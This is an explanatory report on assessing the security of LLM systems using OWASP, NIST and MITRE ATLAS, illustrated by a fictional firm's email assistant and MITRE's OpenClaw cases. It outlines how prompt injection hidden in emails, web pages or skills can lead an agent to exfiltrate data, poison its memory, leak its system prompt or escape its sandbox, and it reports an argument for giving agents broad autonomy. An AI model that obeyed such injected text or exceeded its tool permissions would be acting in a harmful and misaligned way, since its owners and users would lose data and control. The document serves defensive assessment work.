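# Combining risk lists, governance frameworks and attacker matrices in LLM security assessments

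## Three ways of describing the security of an LLM system

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting how a given passage continues. Companies build LLMs into customer service, office software and programming tools. A security assessment of such a system systematically examines how someone could use it to harm its owner or users, and whether the safeguards around it would prevent this.

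Assessors can start from three kinds of published framework. A risk list is a short, usually ranked list of the most common or most serious problems. The best known for LLMs is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. A governance framework sets out what an organisation should decide, do and record to manage risk. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An attacker matrix is a catalogue of attacker behaviour arranged by the attacker's goals. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains one for AI systems called ATLAS. An assessor can apply all three to one system, but results from one do not carry over neatly into another because the first lists problems, the second lists organisational tasks and the third lists attacker behaviour.

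### The parts of an LLM system

At a fictional engineering firm, staff use an assistant for email and documents. When an employee asks what a supplier wrote about a delivery date, the assistant searches the mailbox and the shared files, answers, and offers to draft a reply or book a meeting.

An outside provider owns the model, and the firm pays to use it over the internet. The firm's developers begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains plain-language instructions about whom the assistant serves and what it should refuse. Since the model was not trained on the firm's own files, the application looks up relevant emails and documents each time someone asks a question and adds the passages to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system prompt, question and retrieved passages together form the context, which is the model's only source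 of information apart from its training.

The assistant also has tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call. They search the mailbox, send messages and create calendar entries. Tools make the assistant an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes a cycle in which software acts on the model's output and adds the result to the context, which the model then uses to produce its next output. The assistant's memory keeps notes from one session to the next, such as project names and an employee's preferences.

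The chat window is a separate part of the system. If it turns the model's output into live links and images, an employee's browser may contact whatever web address the model wrote. The system also depends on suppliers, few of which the firm controls: the model provider, the maker of the search index, and the volunteers who write the underlying open-source libraries.

### Prompt injection and controls

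Prompt injection is input that makes a model act against its developer's intent. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads.

Suppose a stranger emails the firm an ordinary-looking enquiry. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added an instruction for the assistant to find the latest price list and mail it to an outside address. Nobody at the firm has to open the email. A week later, an employee asks for a summary of recent enquiries, and the retrieval step places the email, including the hidden instruction, in the context alongside the system prompt and the employee's question. The model has a tool for sending mail and may follow the instruction.

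Prompt injection works because an LLM receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent remedy, because it exploits the ability to follow natural language that makes the model useful. If Cheah is right, a tester can offer only statistical assurance, by reporting how often the attack succeeded in a given number of attempts.

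*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats indirect injection as a mismatch of authority. The employee, unlike the sender of an email, may direct the assistant, but this difference disappears once text from both is in the same context. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, a document or a database record, and doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent. The survey cites tests by Maloyan and colleagues on coding agents in commercial use, in which attacks succeeded 50–80% of the time across model families.

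A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that someone can put in place and check. The firm could strip hidden text from incoming mail before it reaches the model. It could also require the employee's approval before the assistant sends any message outside the company, which limits what the injection can achieve but doesn't prevent it. Organisational controls include a contract clause obliging the model provider to report incidents and a named person who reads the logs every week.

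### Three questions and three units

A risk list describes what can go wrong, one entry per risk. Each entry in the OWASP list documents a risk, scenarios in which attackers exploit it, and mitigations, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) says the list is intended for developers, data scientists and security professionals. It is probably most useful to developers who want to know what to fix first. The list is brief, however, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for giving little detail on how attacks appear in practice and for being hard to turn into controls.

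A governance framework sets out who must do what. Its unit is the outcome, a result that an organisation should achieve, and its usual readers are risk managers and auditors. Outcomes describe a well-run organisation. Under Govern 2.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), for example, roles and lines of communication for AI risk are documented and clear to staff. Few outcomes name an attack. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models that companies rent as a service, accordingly places the NIST framework at the level of risk management and obligations, together with the EU AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

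An attacker matrix describes how an attacker proceeds. Its basic unit is the technique, a method of reaching a goal. The goal at each stage of an attack is called a tactic. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base that draws on observed attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, the groups that attack an organisation's systems with its permission. Red teams use it to plan exercises, and defenders use it to decide what to monitor. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, values ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary. In its experience, teams without one overlook risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

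The company assistant acts on instructions hidden in an incoming email. The table describes this one weakness in each of the three units. The year in the OWASP code marks the edition.

| Kind of framework | Question | Unit | The email weakness in that unit | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list (OWASP Top 10) | What goes wrong? | Entry | LLM01:2026, prompt injection | Developer |
| Governance framework (NIST AI RMF) | Who must do what? | Outcome | Measure 2.7: the organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the result | Risk manager or auditor |
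| Attacker matrix (MITRE ATLAS) | How does an attacker proceed? | Technique | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection: the attacker plants prompts in a data source that the model reads | Red team or defender |

The table omits some details. Because the firm rents its model, the weakness is also relevant to Govern 6.1, which concerns policies for third-party risk, and Map 4.2, which covers identifying and documenting the organisation's controls for every component, including bought-in ones. MITRE's ATLAS definition of *Indirect* also describes the attacker's purpose, which may be to gain a foothold in the system or to target the unwitting user.

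### Why the units do not translate one to one

The three entries in the fourth column differ in scope. LLM01:2026 covers both direct and indirect injection, while AML.T0051.001 covers only indirect injection. Measure 2.7 is broader than either because it concerns the security of the whole system, including attacks that no catalogue lists yet.

A weakness, an attacker's action and an organisational result such as Measure 2.7 also differ in kind, and careful wording cannot make them equivalent. The firm can achieve Measure 2.7 by evaluating security and documenting the result, even if the evaluation finds the assistant highly vulnerable. It can also fix the email problem without telling anyone and still fall short of the outcome.

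The items also vary in breadth. *From Models to Services* notes that LLM10:2025, unbounded consumption, covers both running up a victim's bill and copying a model by querying it repeatedly. ATLAS has separate techniques for cost harvesting, denial of service and extracting information through a model's query interface. Some items have no counterpart. For example, a catalogue of attacker techniques has no entry for unclear job descriptions, though these may be why nobody fixed the mail tool.

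Farinha (2026) describes this problem in *AppSec Core*. Farinha had written a manual of secure software development and wanted to know whether it covered what outside standards require. Comparing the manual with each standard in turn failed because every source had its own units and level of detail. A single requirement in one could match part of a task in another, a safeguard in a third and the fix for several weaknesses in a fourth. Farinha instead wrote the engineering content down once, in a common form of 259 elements, and compared everything with that. The common form separates what must be true, how a team achieves it, what mechanism implements it and what artefact proves it. It leaves out work that falls more to the organisation than to its engineers, such as board reporting and supplier contracts, and a good deal of any governance framework is work of that sort.

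What people can do is state relationships. A mapping is a stated relationship between an item of one framework and an item of another, and a crosswalk is a table of mappings between two or more frameworks. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, warn that many existing mappings record only that two items are related. Their example pairs an "Identity Governance" control in some standard with NIST's control for account management. A reader cannot tell from the pairing whether the two are equivalent, whether one is a component or a prerequisite of the other, or whether they merely overlap, and so has to go back and read both documents. (They keep the term "concept crosswalk" for bare pairings of this kind; general usage is looser.)

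The same goes for the assistant. A crosswalk row that pairs LLM01:2026 with Measure 2.7 is true but close to useless until someone specifies how the two are related. Testing for prompt injection is one part of evaluating security, so work on LLM01:2026 helps to achieve Measure 2.7. But a firm may evaluate security at length and never test for prompt injection.

An assessor also has to choose how detailed a mapping to make. Scarfone and colleagues point out that mapping to the 20 broad families in NIST's control catalogue is quicker than mapping to individual controls but generally less valuable, and that mapping a source with a thousand fine-grained items may take more time than is available.

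Coverage is the share of one framework's content that something else addresses. A coverage figure is hard to interpret unless its author says whether it counts items or what the items contain. If the firm's testers have at least one test for nine of the ten OWASP entries, they can report 90% coverage of entries. But if they test prompt injection only through the chat box, they miss injection by email, the assistant's most serious weakness, even though its entry counts as covered. Farinha reports that 194 of the 202 objectives, practices and mechanisms in AppSec Core, about 96%, have links to items in outside sources. This figure measures how many of AppSec Core's own elements have at least one link, not how much of the outside sources AppSec Core holds.

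### What an assessment produces

An assessment should give its reader a scope, findings, an order of priority and evidence. None of the three kinds of framework provides these by itself. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) observes that the NIST framework is deliberately non-prescriptive, that ATLAS has no assessment steps and that the OWASP list has no method for the system's life cycle. Its procedure has six phases: define the scope, discover the assets, model the threats, look for vulnerabilities, attempt to exploit them, and report with prioritized fixes.

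The scope specifies which parts and which version of the system the assessors examined. In the company assistant, the rented model is difficult to assess because the firm can test it from outside but cannot inspect its internals. A finding is a specific weakness in a specific part under stated conditions.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their procedure on a chatbot much like the invented assistant. It used a small open model (Llama-3-8b) to answer product questions and took customer emails into its context. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five categories and ran each three times. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time overall, and 75% of the time for indirect injection through retrieved documents. After they stripped markup from retrieved text and wrapped emails in labels marking them as data, the overall rate fell to 15% and the indirect injection rate to 10%. These results are weak evidence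 of how a current commercial model would fare, because the test covered one small model in a sandbox, with 30 runs per category, and reviewers judged success from the model's responses.

To set priorities, they multiply likelihood by impact, each scored from one to five. The email attack scored 4 × 5 = 20 (critical) before the fixes and 2 × 5 = 10 (medium) after them. The impact score stayed at five because a successful attack would do as much harm as before. They concede that such scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

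Evidence lets somebody else check the result. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, advise keeping the prompt, output, verdict and violation label from every test run. They caution that success rates vary between sessions, so a single session proves little. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, use configuration files, scan reports and similar records instead of attacks. They score each control from 0 to 3 from these records, then compute how feasible each ATLAS technique remains, and every result can be traced back to the file behind it. ATLAS describes its mitigations too broadly to automate the whole process, so a person first has to map each mitigation to checkable controls.

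Srivastava and colleagues recommend using the frameworks together, with ATLAS for designing attack scenarios, OWASP entries for organising families of tests, and the NIST framework for running the work and keeping its records. In a test of the company assistant, for example, text hidden in an incoming email might cause the mail tool to send an internal document to an outside address in 11 of 20 attempts. The testers keep the email, the model's outputs and the mail log. They rate the finding critical because anyone who knows a staff address can try the attack, and they propose that the assistant ask the employee before it sends mail outside the firm. The developers file the finding under LLM01:2026, the red team records it as AML.T0051.001, and the auditor uses the test report as evidence for Measure 2.7.

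## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications as a risk list

OWASP has long published a Top 10 of security risks in web applications, and in 2023 it released a similar list for applications built on LLMs. The LLM project's founder, Steve Wilson, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. The second edition, known as the 2025 edition, is dated November 2024. The third came out in August 2026.

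*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an overview on the Taiwanese developer site iThome, reports that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was already available elsewhere on OWASP's site. Most entries have a new number in the 2026 edition, so "LLM03" without a year could mean either supply chain or excessive agency.

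### The ten entries of the 2026 edition

The right-hand column applies each entry to the engineering firm's email and document assistant.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example in the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against its developer's intent | Hidden text in an enquiry tells the assistant to mail out the price list |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential or regulated data through an unauthorised channel | An answer to one employee includes another's salary |
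| LLM03:2026 Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, and a bad output becomes a damaging action | The assistant needs only to read the shared files but can also delete them, and does |
| LLM04:2026 Supply chain | A model, software package or dataset from outside is faulty or compromised | An update to an open-source library steals passwords |
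| LLM05:2026 Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shapes the model, sometimes to plant a hidden trigger | The provider trains the model on web pages that an attacker has seeded |
| LLM06:2026 Unbounded consumption | Nothing limits the use of the model, which allows outages, ruinous bills or copying of the model | One request sets off thousands of repeated searches overnight |
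| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | False or unsupported output is credible enough for a person or program to act on it | The assistant invents a delivery date and books a meeting around it |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts or infers material that the application keeps hidden in the context | A user gets the assistant to print its system prompt, which contains a password |
| LLM09:2026 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the retrieval index leak or corrupt what the model reads | A trainee's search returns passages from board papers |
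| LLM10:2026 Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | The chat window loads an image from a web address into which the model has written stolen text |

The embeddings in LLM09 are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages. A retrieval system stores them in an index and finds relevant passages by looking for similar numbers. An index can fail to enforce access rights, and it can also leak text because attackers can sometimes reconstruct a passage from its embedding.

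Several entries are broader than their names suggest. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the web security company Invicti, LLM01 now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as well as instructions that reach the assistant's memory or document store and affect every later session that reads them. LLM08 replaces an entry that covered only the system prompt, and now also covers descriptions of the model's tools and policy text that the application retrieves. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it. The harm depends on what is leaked, which could be anything from a harmless list of polite phrases to a password that opens a database.

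### How OWASP ranked the entries

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that his team built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, could not influence the order of the list.

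The practitioners' vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incident record for 25%. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product, and because a single noisy year of data could otherwise outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They consider the incident record's 25% enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the record differ widely.

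Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives the formula that combines the vote with the incident record. A weighted average of ranks does not fit the published order. Prompt injection came first in the vote and would have come eleventh or lower on incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti says sensitive information disclosure is the only entry on which the vote and the record fully agree. If it came second in both, its average would be 2 and it would lead the list.

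Combining scores could produce the published order, because scores record how far one risk leads another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompt injection scored 100 in the vote and 20 on incidents, while disclosure scored 70 and 90. At OWASP's weights, prompt injection would total 80 and disclosure 75. At equal weights, they would total 60 and 80, and the order would reverse. Whatever formula OWASP used, prompt injection's first place depends on how heavily OWASP weights the vote relative to the incident record, because prompt injection ranks first if only the vote counts and is absent from the list if only incidents count.

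Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, the largest climb in the top half of the list. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who sees this as the clearest agreement between expert judgement and the record. Invicti says the same of sensitive information disclosure in one place and of excessive agency in another, perhaps because expert judgement and the record agree on the rank of the first and on the direction in which the second moved. The Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術 (2026), in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回*, notes that OWASP added little to the text of the entry, and concludes that a danger practitioners had already described has now surfaced in practice.

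The same column shows much more new material on agents under prompt injection. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, which anyone can write to but staff trust. An employee's assistant reads the text and acts on it with the employee's access rights, which may let it copy a database that the attacker could not reach directly.

### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

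OWASP attributes the missing prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". It says teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). If OWASP is right, the public count understates how dangerous prompt injection would be without those defences.

OWASP's argument relies on the difference between the risk a system would face without its controls and the risk that remains with them. Incident records can measure only the remaining risk. A firm deciding whether to keep paying for its mail filter needs to know the risk without it, and OWASP is right that a low incident count cannot settle that. But firms also defend themselves against supply chain attacks and data leaks. If a high count means that a risk is serious and a low count means that teams are fighting it, no count could ever move prompt injection from first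 place. OWASP's explanation therefore needs support from evidence outside the incident record.

Suppose the engineering firm runs its assistant for a year and reports no prompt injection. A public database would not show whether nobody tried, attackers tried and failed, they succeeded without anyone noticing, or the firm noticed and kept quiet.

Records of attempted attacks would help to distinguish these explanations. If defence explains the low count, logs should show many attempts and few successes, and firms with weak controls should suffer more harm than similar firms with strong ones. Researchers could also put unprotected decoy assistants online with fake mailboxes. Frequent attacks on the decoys would count against the idea that the risk is low, while a year without attacks would suggest that few attackers are interested yet.

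Testing for under-reporting requires a different comparison, between public databases and confidential records such as insurance claims or the case files of firms that investigate breaches. Every kind of incident would show some gap, but a much larger gap for prompt injection than for, say, supply chain attacks would suggest that prompt injection is especially under-reported.

There are reasons to expect gaps in the public record of attacks on LLM applications. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in products that many organisations install. If a stranger extracts a price list from one firm's own assistant, there may be no product to file a report against. The theft is also hard to spot, because the logs show an authorised assistant sending an ordinary email. A new European law may improve the record for products. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin,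 2026) reports that since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. But the law doesn't govern how a firm deploys an agent, so an attack on an in-house assistant could still go unrecorded.

How records are sorted could also lower the count. In the price list attack, prompt injection (LLM01) is the cause and disclosure (LLM02) is the harm. A classifier that assigns each record one category based on harm would count the attack only under LLM02. The incident database *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* avoids this by allowing several OWASP codes per record. Its 7,725 records, which may overlap with OWASP's corpus, include breaches, published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and one record for each test in garak, a tool that scans LLMs for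 weaknesses. Counting all of these together would measure research activity as much as harm. Labels for incident type and level of vetting let users separate these kinds of records.

The evidence so far only partly supports the defence explanation. Most attacks on Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's chatbot failed after their fixes, which shows that controls can work. But the attacks that Maloyan and colleagues ran against commercial coding agents succeeded at least half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deployed defences stop most attempts. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them.

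Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, nevertheless reads the low count as a sign that defences are working, as does Invicti. This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. A more modest claim would be that many models do get fooled, but in systems where they can do little harm, so there is nothing to report. Confirming this would require tests of whole systems, not just models, that record both whether the model obeyed the injected instruction and whether any damage followed.

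Prompt injection still belongs near the top of the list because the attack takes little effort, works in tests and has no complete remedy. These are better reasons for its ranking than the incident count, which does not currently show that defences are succeeding or that the danger is small.

### Misinformation and the opposite disagreement

Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. Invicti describes this as the widest gap on the list. Misinformation ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025, and Invicti thinks that is probably still too low.

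OWASP's explanation is that the consequences of a wrong answer have changed. When a chatbot only produced text on a screen, a sceptical reader could catch the mistake, and on this account practitioners voted with last year's chatbots in mind. Now a model's answer may trigger a tool, enter a program's code or instruct another agent. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files a critical ticket, after which an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

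Another possible explanation is the mix of sources. A database of AI harms can include cases with no attacker, such as a customer who relied on a false answer. Vulnerability databases contain few of these, because a model's ordinary mistakes are seldom flaws that somebody can patch. Misinformation would therefore rank higher the more records OWASP took from the harm database. Security practitioners may have ranked it low because they see their job as stopping attackers, and someone else in the firm may be responsible for accuracy.

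Ranking the incidents separately by source would test this. If misinformation ranks high only among the AI harms, the disagreement is largely about what belongs in a security list. If it also ranks high in records of software failures, OWASP's explanation becomes more plausible. Counting the cases in which a program acted on the wrong answer before anyone read it would be a more direct test.

The OWASP list differs greatly from the incident record on two risks. OWASP gives reasons to discount the record on prompt injection but accepts it as a correction on misinformation. Both decisions may be right, but the incident count cannot justify either without an explanation of how incidents get recorded.

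### The model as component and as actor

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries coded ASI01 to ASI10. Its risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The 2026 LLM list is the first edition to explicitly distinguish its scope from that of the Agentic list. It covers the model as a component of an application, while the Agentic list covers the model as an actor that can call tools, carry memory between sessions and affect other systems.

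*OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes the same division as one between a model layer and an execution layer. If the assistant summarises a supplier's email and an employee reads the summary before deciding what to do, the model is a component, and a false summary is LLM07:2026. Hidden text in the email might instead cause the assistant to save a false note about the supplier's bank details. If the assistant reads the note a week later and emails those details to the accounts department, the model is an actor, and the Agentic list is more useful for the poisoned memory and the misused mail tool.

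The component/actor division separates two ways of looking at a system more cleanly than it separates systems or incidents. Excessive agency is third on the LLM list, although it concerns what a model can do with its tools, and the entries for excessive agency and unbounded consumption both cross-reference the Agentic list. The poisoned note also falls under LLM01:2026, which covers injected instructions that persist in memory. Claw Times reports that OWASP mapped all eight incidents in its early 2026 round-up to both lists. In one of them, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies. Neither half of the division describes this case well, because the model was part of the attackers' equipment and not of any application the victims had built.

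The company assistant should be tested against both lists because it has tools and a memory. A test plan based on the LLM list alone could cover only the mail tool's permissions and omit how a false note in memory affects decisions a week later. An application that only answers questions, with no tools or memory, needs the second list much less.

### What the list is good for

The list gives developers, testers and managers in different firms shared names for the same problems. The new edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, so a tester who writes LLM08:2026 in a report can expect the reader to recognise it or find the definition quickly. An appendix links the entries to nine outside frameworks.

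The fixes probably matter more to developers than the order of the list. OWASP advises limiting excessive agency by giving the model fewer tools, giving each tool fewer functions and granting narrower permissions. Capping the number of requests is no longer enough to prevent unbounded consumption, because one request may lead a model to reason at length and call many other services. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that firms also need budgets for each user, limits on the steps an agent may take, and automatic cut-offs. The fixes for improper output handling are older and include encoding text to suit its destination and keeping database commands separate from data.

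Eric compared the mitigations across all ten entries. Six rely on a few established principles: give each part only the access it needs, enforce permissions outside the model, and check output before other software uses it. Supply chain and poisoning need a different approach, because the damage may already be in the model or data before anyone asks a question. The other two entries also need separate controls, with spending limits for unbounded consumption and fact-checking for misinformation. A developer who builds the controls shared by the six entries would make progress on more than half the list without working through it in order.

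The advice throughout the document is to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model cannot break anything important. In the ReversingLabs article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, supports this approach because permissions can be fixed and predictable even when the model is not. If an assistant's credentials give access to only one customer's records, a hidden instruction cannot make it fetch anyone else's. Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests that carry the user's own limited access rights, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and that readers should bear this in mind.

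Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, accepts the advice in principle but disputes the high ranking of excessive agency. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own faults, and that restricting it may make it less secure. He also doubts approval steps and other gates, because an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time and nobody can review it in advance. He would put more effort into noticing failures quickly and correcting their causes. This approach suits mistakes a firm can undo, but it is much less convincing for the price list, which a firm cannot recall after emailing it. In that case, limiting what the mail tool can send does not require anyone to predict the model's behaviour.

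### What a ranked list leaves out

The list ranks risks relative to one another, so an entry can fall without becoming less serious. Improper output handling (LLM10:2026) dropped from fifth place to tenth, even though its scope grew to include terminals that interpret control codes in a model's output and chat windows that fetch links automatically. Patel attributes the drop to the risks above it becoming more urgent, so the lower rank is not a reason to remove output checks. The order also doesn't account for the particular system being assessed. If an assistant's chat window loads images from any address, LLM10:2026 may deserve attention before LLM04:2026.

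With only ten places, OWASP also had to leave categories out, and its own incident data implies that it left out a common one. If prompt injection would have ranked eleventh or lower by number of recorded incidents, at least ten categories had more. The list has only nine other entries, so it omits at least one of those categories. The missing category may be a catch-all for miscellaneous cases, or something practitioners did not regard as an LLM risk. An assessor who tests all ten entries cannot assume that those tests cover the common failures.

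The entries also overlap. The hidden email counts as prompt injection when the assistant obeys it, excessive agency because the mail tool needs no approval, and sensitive information disclosure when the price list leaves the firm. Two careful testers could file the same weakness under different codes, so their totals for each entry would differ. OWASP acknowledges the overlap in a diagram that Eric describes. The diagram has an outer ring of ways into a system, a middle ring of weaknesses that amplify an attack, and the resulting harms at the centre. The middle ring contains excessive agency, hidden context exposure, embedding weaknesses and improper output handling, which have dashed borders because each can belong to more than one part of the diagram.

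It is harder to tell from the list who is responsible for each risk. The firm rents its model, so only the provider can check the training data for poisoning, while the firm's developers control the mail tool's permissions and its managers decide how much risk to accept. LLM05:2026 describes a problem and suggests fixes, but someone at the firm still has to work out which fixes the contract requires the provider to make.

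The diagram's rings suggest a rough direction of attack, from the outside inwards, but the entries do not record a sequence. A defender cannot learn from the codes LLM01, LLM03 and LLM02 that the attacker needed a staff address, that the email sat in the mailbox for a week, or that the attack began only when an employee asked about recent enquiries. A scan of stored mail during that week could have found the white text before the assistant read it.

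## MITRE ATLAS as an attacker matrix, and its OpenClaw investigation

An assessor can use MITRE ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, to map the sequence of an attack. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and larger catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks.

### How MITRE built ATLAS

ATLAS is a table with one column for each tactic. Each column lists the techniques that serve that tactic, and some techniques have sub-techniques. For example, LLM prompt injection can be direct, indirect or triggered. In a triggered injection, a later event sets off instructions that the attacker planted earlier. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are broad safeguards that MITRE links to the techniques they counter, and case studies, which break an attack into steps and label each step with a technique.

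When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's launch notes (2021). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page for security analysts, describes the two tactics that ATLAS adds. In AI Model Access, the attacker becomes able to query a model or reach its weights, the numbers that training produced. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on. The hidden email at the engineering firm mostly involves goals inherited from ATT&CK, such as getting in and taking data out, but the attacker reaches them in a new way, by writing to a model.

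The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives full counts for the September 2025 release, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports the November figures from MITRE's changelog.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (data v2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 | MITRE |
| September 2025 (data v5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
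| November 2025 (v5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | – | – | 57 | CyberDefenders |

Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns agents. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to steal data. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, mostly banks and technology firms, helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

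ATT&CK is still far larger than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 release for the part that covers company networks. That part also has 1,770 analytics, which describe how to spot an attacker's behaviour in logs. MITRE's September 2025 count for ATLAS includes nothing comparable, so a defender who finds a technique there must do more work to detect it.

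### What the maturity label means

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence that it works:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system has shown it to be effective.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

Users can filter the matrix by these grades. A firm with little time might start with the realized techniques and leave the feasible ones for later.

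A single real incident is enough to make a technique realized, and the grade stays the same whether attackers use it once or every day, so the grades don't measure likelihood. A technique also moves from demonstrated to realized only if somebody notices an attack and reports it, so the under-reporting that may affect OWASP's incident counts may affect the grades too.

Vectra AI calls the 42 case studies in the November release "real-world", but the collection includes demonstrations by researchers as well as attacks by criminals, so the number of case studies is not a count of attacks.

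### Four OpenClaw cases

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Users can extend it with skills, add-on packages that developers share through an online registry. It can act across a user's systems without continuous supervision, so it has the same weaknesses as the engineering firm's assistant but can usually do more damage.

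On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases that security researchers had reported over the previous two weeks or so. The table lists the main steps of each case.

| Case | What researchers found or showed | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interfaces, 25 January (AML.CS0048) | Hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces were open to the internet | Open interface → credentials from the configuration file → instructions typed into the chat → use of the agent's skills → full control of the container it ran in |
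| Poisoned skill, 26 January (AML.CS0049) | A skill in the public registry could run an attacker's code on the user's computer | Malicious skill → hidden prompt → code execution |
| One-click takeover, 1 February (AML.CS0050) | Opening a malicious link could hand over the user's whole computer | Malicious link → changed agent configuration → escape from the sandbox |
| Remote control, 3 February (AML.CS0051) | A web page could turn the agent into a lasting foothold for an attacker | Indirect prompt injection → unapproved tool use → lasting instructions in later system prompts → commands from a remote server |

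The container and the sandbox are isolated environments meant to keep a compromised program away from the rest of the computer. In the poisoned skill case, the researchers also exploited programming interface flaws to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. In the last case, researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control the model, so that text from a web page looked like part of the system's own instructions.

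MITRE's analysts turned these reports into sequences by matching each step to an ATLAS technique. They then combined the sequences into one graph, in which cases that use the same technique pass through the same point. The full records are more detailed than the table. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a third-party copy of the first case, divides it into ten steps with ten techniques.

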